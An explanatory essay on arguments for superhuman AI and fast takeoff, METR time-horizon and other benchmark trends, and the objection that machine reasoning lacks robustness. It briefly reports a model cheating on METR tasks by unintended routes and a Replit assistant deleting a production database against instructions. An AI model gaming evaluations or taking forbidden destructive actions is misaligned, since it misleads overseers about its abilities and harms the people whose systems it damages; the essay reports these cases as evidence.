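# Whether superhuman AI and a fast takeoff are plausible, and the objection that machines lack the robustness of a healthy human mind

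## What is claimed and what is disputed

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that clearly exceeds the best people, either in one field, as chess programs have done for decades, or in nearly all fields. Human-level AI can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can do, at least as well. A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Some writers expect a fast takeoff through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Some sceptics answer that machine reasoning fails in situations that a healthy human mind can handle, and that this weakness will delay human-level AI or keep any takeoff slow.

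### Good's argument and what others added

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic three-step case for superhuman AI and a fast takeoff in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still.

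*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes Good, who expected an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his argument doesn't depend on it. The larger gap is that the argument assumes the machine already exists. It includes no reason to think anyone will build one and no estimate of how long each round of design would take.

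Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the singularity, a name he popularised, because people's models of the future stop working there. He expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. He distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which think as a person does but faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which think better. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of experience, would produce any human insight. He allowed that none of this might happen, because if single neurons compute far more than most people believe, the computers of his day might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

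In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke the argument into premises, so that an opponent has to pick one to reject. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises were that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after that, and AI++ soon after that, unless "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop intervene. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. For the step from AI to AI+ he relied on extendible methods, which people can easily improve once they have them. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, while machine learning, which produced the present systems, probably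 is.

The step from AI+ to AI++ needs what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's reasoning relied on something like this thesis without stating it, and the thesis can fail. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. The results of growth models of the self-improvement loop depend largely on whether gains from AI research shrink in this way.

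Chalmers made two further points that matter more now than they did in 2010. First, the argument needs only a capacity that amplifies itself and correlates with the capacities people care about, not a single thing called intelligence. His example was programming ability. Second, he distinguished a "speed explosion" from the intelligence explosion. Suppose human-level machines design new processors, and processor speed doubles with every two years of the machines' own working time. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling at some point, but nobody knows when.

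Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) moved the discussion to speed. A summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

A system's rate of improvement is modelled as optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. This ratio alone doesn't predict how fast a takeoff would be. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, however, optimisation power grows with the system's intelligence, and the outcome depends on whether recalcitrance grows faster.

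### Four claims that people run together

The debate involves four claims: that human-level AI is possible, that it is near, that superhuman AI would follow it, and that it would follow fast. The second claim implies the first, but otherwise serious people hold almost any combination of the four.

In 2010 Chalmers accepted the first and third claims and was open to the fourth, finding "within years" not unreasonable. He doubted the second, saying he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, although he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that such a timetable gives little reason for urgency. He wrote that superintelligence may be likely on Chalmers's time frame, but it would not come in the lifetime of anyone then alive unless people learned to live much longer.

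Others accept that superhuman AI is plausible but doubt that takeoff would be fast. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), a reply to Bostrom, broadly agrees that people will quite likely develop superhuman AI, even if it takes a century. It rejects a takeoff of hours or days because research projects take longer than that, physical experiments take time, and factories have to be built. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a blog post on the state of the debate, suggests that many people who worry little about AI now expect human-level AI within a few years but expect it to change the world only slowly. That combination of views would have looked odd twenty years ago. Some people in this group expect no takeoff at all and think automated science will merely keep economic growth at its usual 2%.

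A few people reject the first claim outright. Chalmers's 2010 article drew 26 commentaries. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he counted about four that endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven that leaned that way or were at least sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven wholehearted ones. One of the seven, Selmer Bringsjord, held that human minds belong to a higher class of computation than any ordinary computer can reach. Another, Igor Aleksander, based his argument partly on how far existing AI was from human level. Chalmers's answer to Aleksander shows why the claims need to be separated. He replied that this distance may cast doubt on human-level AI within years, or perhaps decades, but gives little reason to doubt that it will come within centuries.

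### Measures of takeoff speed

Bostrom defined takeoff speed in calendar time. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a note from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, gives his three classes: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But a government with eight months to respond would be little better off than one with eight days, so it makes more sense to count as fast any takeoff that lasts from days to about a year, which is too short for society to adapt while it happens. The 2018 critic's remark that no scientific project finishes in days is a good point against a fast takeoff as Bostrom defines it, but a much weaker one against a takeoff of eleven months.

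How long AI takes to pass from average human ability to genius also depends on how wide the human range is. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) illustrates this with an invented scale on which an average adult scores 100, Einstein scores 200, and AI gains two points a year. AI would then take fifty years to go from average to Einstein. If the average adult instead scored 98 and Einstein 100, as brain evolution might suggest, AI would take one year at the same rate. The example is a reason to doubt the intuition that the step from ordinary person to genius must be long. By itself it is weak evidence about calendar time, because AI could cover a short distance slowly, as the 2018 critic objected when Bostrom made a similar argument.

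In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff would be a drastic change. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely than a fast one. He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the economy.

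AI Impacts ran the same test on estimates of past world output, using intervals of any length instead of just one year, and only two periods appeared to fail it. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having earlier doubled in four thousand years or less, and it most likely did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. By this measure, a fast takeoff would be very rare, though perhaps not unprecedented. The figures for those millennia are sparse guesses, so they are weak evidence.

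The calendar and economic measures can classify the same takeoff differently. Suppose human-level AI spreads through the economy and output doubles over four years, and then one laboratory's systems go from human level to far beyond it in three days. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test but fast by Bostrom's. Output can also lag behind capability, so growth figures may still look ordinary when a takeoff is well under way. Planned Obsolescence therefore proposes measuring how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes per calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of its scientists and engineers. A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks by economic value, until it could automate 100%, so two people who both say "three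 years" may mean different periods.

### Language models and agents

The dispute today is mostly about language models and the agents that developers build from them. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of corrections, the network has learned grammar, facts and much of what looks like reasoning, because all of these help to predict text. In the second stage, developers train the model on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning,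 in which the model attempts a task many times, people or automatic checks score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, and it writes its answer one token at a time, often after long intermediate working.

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes an action, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next action. The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or runs out of time. The loop lets a text predictor write software, run experiments and correct its own mistakes. But if the model misreads something, the misreading also stays in the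 text it reads at later steps.

### The robustness objection

Robustness is the capacity to keep one's competence when the inputs, wording, setting or conditions change in ways that should not matter, and to recover from errors. Its absence is brittleness, a sharp failure after a small or irrelevant change, as when a model solves a problem and then fails it after somebody adds a pointless sentence. The sceptical argument goes like this:

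1. General human-level work needs robustness.
2. Machines lack it.
3. They will not gain it soon.
4. Without it, the self-improvement loop cannot run fast.
5. So no fast takeoff is near.

This objection is to the claims that human-level AI is near and that superhuman AI would quickly follow. Someone can raise it while accepting that human-level AI is possible and that superhuman AI would eventually follow. Unlike Bringsjord's objection, it does not depend on a special theory of the mind.

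The first three premises, if true, put human-level AI some way off. They do not settle the matter by themselves, because the loop might start before AI reaches human level. Chalmers noted that the recursive path could in principle start from a system far below human level overall, if it could improve itself or design better successors, though he found it far from obvious that such systems exist. An AI that could not run a doctor's reception desk competently might still program well enough to speed up AI research, and that research might then produce the missing robustness. The fourth premise has to rule out this route, so the objection depends on it more than its place in the list suggests.

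The premises also differ in kind. The second is about current machines, and anyone can test it. The third is a forecast and the fourth is a causal claim, and if wider debates about AI are a guide, people disagree mainly about these two. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, the opposing sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causal premises, and rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from failures. The study concerned risk in general, not robustness, and one podcast's guests are a narrow sample.

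The word "healthy" matters to the comparison because human minds also break down. People who have not slept for two days lose track of simple tasks, a high fever can cause delirium, and a person in a psychotic episode may reason fluently from a belief that no evidence will change. If machines were compared with people in these states, the second premise would be much harder to defend. The sceptic compares machines with a rested, sane adult doing a task they understand, and claims that machines fail in circumstances where such a person would not. This comparison is fair only if the sceptic says in advance who counts as healthy. If every human mistake is taken as proof that the person was tired or unwell, the healthy mind is robust by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

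## The case from measured progress

The main argument that human-level AI is near extrapolates from past progress. For several years, the length and difficulty of the tasks AI models can do have grown at a fairly steady rate, and a few more years at that rate would bring models to the tasks that make up skilled people's jobs. The argument requires a measure on which progress is steady, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and a reason to think the measured tasks resemble ordinary work, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. Most of the measures are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that at least one of three things must be true: models could reach the top scores on the benchmarks without reaching human level, the present pace is temporary, or human-level AI will arrive in the late 2020s.

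### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by collecting tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people anywhere from a second to more than a day. Each task comes with full instructions, and a program can score the result. Marcus, a critic of the method, describes one of the longer tasks in *The latest AI scaling graph*. It involves writing code that matches payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any transaction twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took nearly 24 hours on average.

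METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, or uses an estimate where it has no reliable times. Each model attempts each task six times as an agent, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

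Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p(t)* is the model's predicted chance of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a model has a two-hour horizon and *β* is 0.7, a value chosen for illustration. The curve then predicts success on about 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Because the formula uses logarithms, the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from ten hours to twenty.

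METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group posts its estimates, explains that the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who has worked on the same code for years, who would probably finish a two-hour task in METR's suite sooner.

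### The series from GPT-4 onwards

The first five rows below come from METR (2026), which re-estimated its horizons in January with a larger suite of 228 tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The value for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound reported in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

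| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
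| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | outside the reliable range |

In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore somewhat too high, but the error is small compared with the rise from minutes to hours.

The doubling time is less certain than the rise because it depends on the starting date. The original study found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's January release found a similar 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In a year, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3, a four-month doubling time by 8, and an 89-day doubling time by 17.

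Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, for largely the same models. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian found a further distortion by letting the data determine how human time converts into difficulty for an AI, instead of assuming that every doubling of time is an equal step. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so a model can go from a three-minute to a thirty-minute horizon much more easily than from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that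 two-to-thirty-minute range, and according to Lee, OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes by December 2024, so some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve than the same proportional growth would be at longer horizons.

The flat stretch did not affect the later growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed it. The horizon rose about twelvefold between that model and Opus 4.6, less than a year later, so it doubled about every three months. The uncertainty in Opus 4.6's horizon alone means the doubling time could be from about two to five months.

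### Above 16 hours

METR can only locate the 50% point if the suite has enough tasks that the model usually completes and enough that it usually fails. By early 2026 the suite was running short of tasks that the best models usually failed. METR described the enlarged suite as "now nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks, because in January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

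METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a single scoring decision can change a result in this range. The model cheated on some tasks, passing them by a route the task was not meant to allow. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), its horizon is 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The longest task in the suite takes a person about 30 hours, so the higher figure comes from extending the fitted curve far past the last data point. For the question of human-level AI, 11.3 hours is the better figure, because a pass obtained by cheating leaves open whether the model can do the task.

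METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months. These numbers are third-hand, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Even so, the numbers count against the forecast in *METR Time Horizons* that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, and that these gains would shrink once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. The slowdown may still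 happen in 2027.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One group's software tasks would be weak evidence for a claim about AI in general. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd counts 37 of them in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Combining benchmarks helps because a single one can't separate two models if it is too easy or too hard for both. Epoch's statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that overlapping results link old models to new ones. On the index's scale, which has arbitrary units, Epoch puts GPT-4 at about 126, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167.

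Epoch estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The writer and investor Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon, measured at 80% success. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a doubling every 3.7 months. The agreement with METR is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both measures follow the same models and rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

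Epoch AI also thinks that a faster trend began in early 2024. It found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. It found no clear speed-up on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempted without external tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out. Anthropic's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to a METR investigation covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

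Whether any of this progress counts as "exponential" depends partly on how it is measured. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A small gain in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A straight line on Epoch's chart therefore cannot show that ability is rising at a constant rate. The objection applies less to the time horizon, because an hour of human work means something outside the benchmark, but Fithian's flat stretch shows that hours are uneven units of difficulty too.

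### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments, like simple video games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

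Both scores date from the same day, but they come from different harnesses, the programs that run the agent's loop and control what the model sees of its earlier moves. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the 99.9% comes from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing a long history. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. Even so, a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is remarkable on a test that people find easy and machines had almost entirely failed.

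The 37-point gap between the two scores can be read as evidence against the robustness objection or for it. On the first reading, Astra has most of the reasoning it needs and better record-keeping supplies the rest, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to fix brittleness with ordinary software. On the second, a supposedly general reasoner is brittle if its score changes that much when the program around it changes. People also do better with a notebook, so the comparison with humans should specify what each side is allowed to use.

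The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5% when the set launched in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, later found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers and issued a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but correcting the errors could not plausibly account for a rise from about 5% to 97.6%.

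### An extrapolation to one working month

Take 16 hours as the starting point, the lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a working month of 167 hours as the target. The number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right)\approx 3.4$$

| Doubling time | Time to a 167-hour horizon | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 10 months | February 2027 |
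| 4 months | about 13.5 months | May 2027 |
| 7 months | about 24 months | spring 2028 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by little more than a year, which would hardly matter if METR's tasks were a fair sample of intellectual work. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week allows a rough check of the doubling times. Starting from 16 hours in April, the horizon would reach about 38 hours by September if it doubled every four months, about 52 if it doubled every 89 days, and about 26 if it doubled every seven months. The reported week fits four months best, but the starting value is only a lower bound and the new suite contains different tasks, so the other two rates remain possible.

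The calculation also assumes that whatever drives the trend, including growth in computing power, will continue. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that the computing power used for AI historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons did before 2024. It argues that keeping up that pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars, so progress would probably slow if human-level AI had not arrived by then. All three doubling times give a one-month horizon well before 2030.

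Some people expect the curve to bend upwards instead. Todd reports their reasoning that an AI with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also be able to do tasks of several months. A good objection from one of his readers is that a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature after a few weeks with little supervision can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code. Longer jobs may need new skills, and we can't tell what those skills are from a smooth curve on shorter jobs.

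### Whether benchmark tasks stand in for work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. Witkin's critique, *Against the METR graph*, relies partly on METR's own list of the differences. A program scores every task, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. None involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely does lasting damage. Witkin concludes that the graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because plenty of paid work consists of well-specified programming, but the list does identify where benchmark scores might not predict performance on the job.

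METR's results support part of the criticism. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. In its November update, METR tested judgement directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities are improving too, though. Faisal adds that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are still too few such tasks to fit a reliable trend.

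A plausible cause of the weakness on judgement is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can check, so companies can train hardest on the kind of work that benchmarks measure. A benchmark curve may therefore show progress on that work accurately but overstate progress on other work.

Defenders of the extrapolation can accept all this and reply that AI progress on other work is just further behind. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth rates from very different starting levels on benchmarks in areas such as self-driving and computer use, though with less robust data. If the growth rate is the same across fields, a lag only delays the result. At four months per doubling, a field where horizons are ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months, behind.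 So the dispute is about whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is stable or growing.

The best evidence on that comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete actual research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were still far from completing week-long tasks half the time, but they improved at close to the rate seen on benchmarks. By October they did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the real improvement could be faster or slower than these figures suggest.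 Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the same company's data because he looks at 80% success, where he finds much slower growth and a widening gap.

Neither side has a strong record of prediction. In 2025 Marcus ridiculed the claim that AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest hour-long cognitive tasks within twelve months. OpenAI's figure of 23% for two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 suggests that the claim was premature. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) that, on the arguments for very fast progress, models could have reached an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5 had just reached two to four hours, depending on the version of METR's suite. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, on METR's central estimate.

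Errors on the sceptical side have often been larger. The best models scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March and 62.7% by September, a rise few people would have expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and practised forecasters, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The fact that no machine could yet do a task has been a poor guide to whether one could a year later, at least for tasks with benchmarks.

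These results weaken the robustness objection less than they weaken most sceptical arguments, because the headline scores don't measure robustness. METR gives a model six attempts at a task, but the wording, tools and starting files stay the same each time. A horizon of 12 hours therefore doesn't show whether the model would still succeed if somebody rephrased the instructions or left an irrelevant file in the folder.

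## What robustness is, and where machine reasoning breaks

Researchers test the sceptic's second premise, that machines lack robustness, by changing something that should not matter and counting the failures that result. They have changed wording, numbers, puzzle size, opponents and tools, and current models handle some of these changes far better than others.

### Measures of robustness

Stability under rewording is the simplest property to define. Write each of *N* problems in *K* ways that should make no difference to the answer, and let $y_{ik}$ equal 1 if the model solves problem *i* in wording *k*, and 0 if it fails. Average accuracy gives every attempt equal weight, while worst-case accuracy credits a problem only if the model solves it in every wording:

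$$A_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}y_{ik}\qquad\qquad A_{\text{worst}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k}\,y_{ik}$$

Suppose a model scores 95% on each of ten wordings of the same problems. Its worst-case accuracy, the share of problems it solves in all ten wordings, depends on how much its failures overlap. This share is 95% if the model fails the same problems every time, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) if its failures are independent, and 50% if it fails no problem in more than one wording. The average is 95% in all three cases, so it is a very poor measure of brittleness.

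The model with the lower worst-case score can also be easier to fix. If its failures are independent, a user could ask the question in all ten wordings and take the majority answer, which would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Taking the majority answer doesn't help with a model that always fails the same problems.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it meets in use. To measure its effect, testers compare the system's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Resistance to hostile inputs is also judged by the worst case, in this instance across every input an opponent might choose. Testers can't list all of those inputs, so they search for one that makes the system fail. Finding one proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that the system has none.

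For repeated runs of the same task, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a measure they call outcome consistency. If an agent solves task *t* in a fraction $\hat p_t$ of its runs, its score over *T* tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, 0.36 if the agent solves it four times in five, and 0 if the agent solves it exactly half the time. An agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, so the score is only useful alongside accuracy. Tests of rewording also need repeated runs of the unchanged question, because a model whose answers vary from run to run will look sensitive to wording even if the wording has no effect.

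A model's ability to tell when it is likely to be wrong has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it solves about 80% of the tasks on which it states 80% confidence. It discriminates well if its confidence is higher on the tasks it solves than on the tasks it fails. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A model that solves 80% of its tasks and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to check.

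None of these scores measures how well a system recovers from errors. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recovery as a criterion for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. The scores also don't measure how much damage a failure does. Most agent failures are harmless, but a few are catastrophic, as when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

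### Altered school arithmetic

The best-known test of harmless changes uses word problems for schoolchildren. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from the popular benchmark GSM8K, turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. They also made longer versions with extra conditions, and a set called NoOp, in which each problem contains a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of five models solved.

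| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered the two small models' scores by four to eight points and GPT-4o's by almost nothing. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing only the numbers. The extra conditions make the problems harder, so that column measures difficulty as well as robustness.

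The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Some models did no better after being shown eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant statement, though certain weaker models improved a good deal. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

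The evidence from new names and numbers has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the original models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between questions and treats the 50 versions of each question as related. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers, and allowing for this removed the effect in about half of those eight. When the researchers tried four other formats for the solved examples in the prompt, five of the eight showed no significant drop in any of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under another group's statistical assumptions. The tests could still miss a real drop of a few points, because there are only 100 original questions to compare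 with, but a small drop in mostly small models is poor support for a claim about whether machines can reason.

Długosz and colleagues did not retest the problems with irrelevant statements, which remain the stronger evidence. GPT-4o lost about 32 points on them, far more than larger numbers could plausibly explain. Some of these problems, though not the kiwi problem, are close to trick questions. In one, the solver must work out how much Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year", and a reader could reasonably wonder why the 10% is there.

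Neither study tested a model from 2026, so the size of the NoOp problem today is uncertain. Results improved during 2024. GPT-4o failed 37% of the NoOp questions, while o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering, failed 23%.

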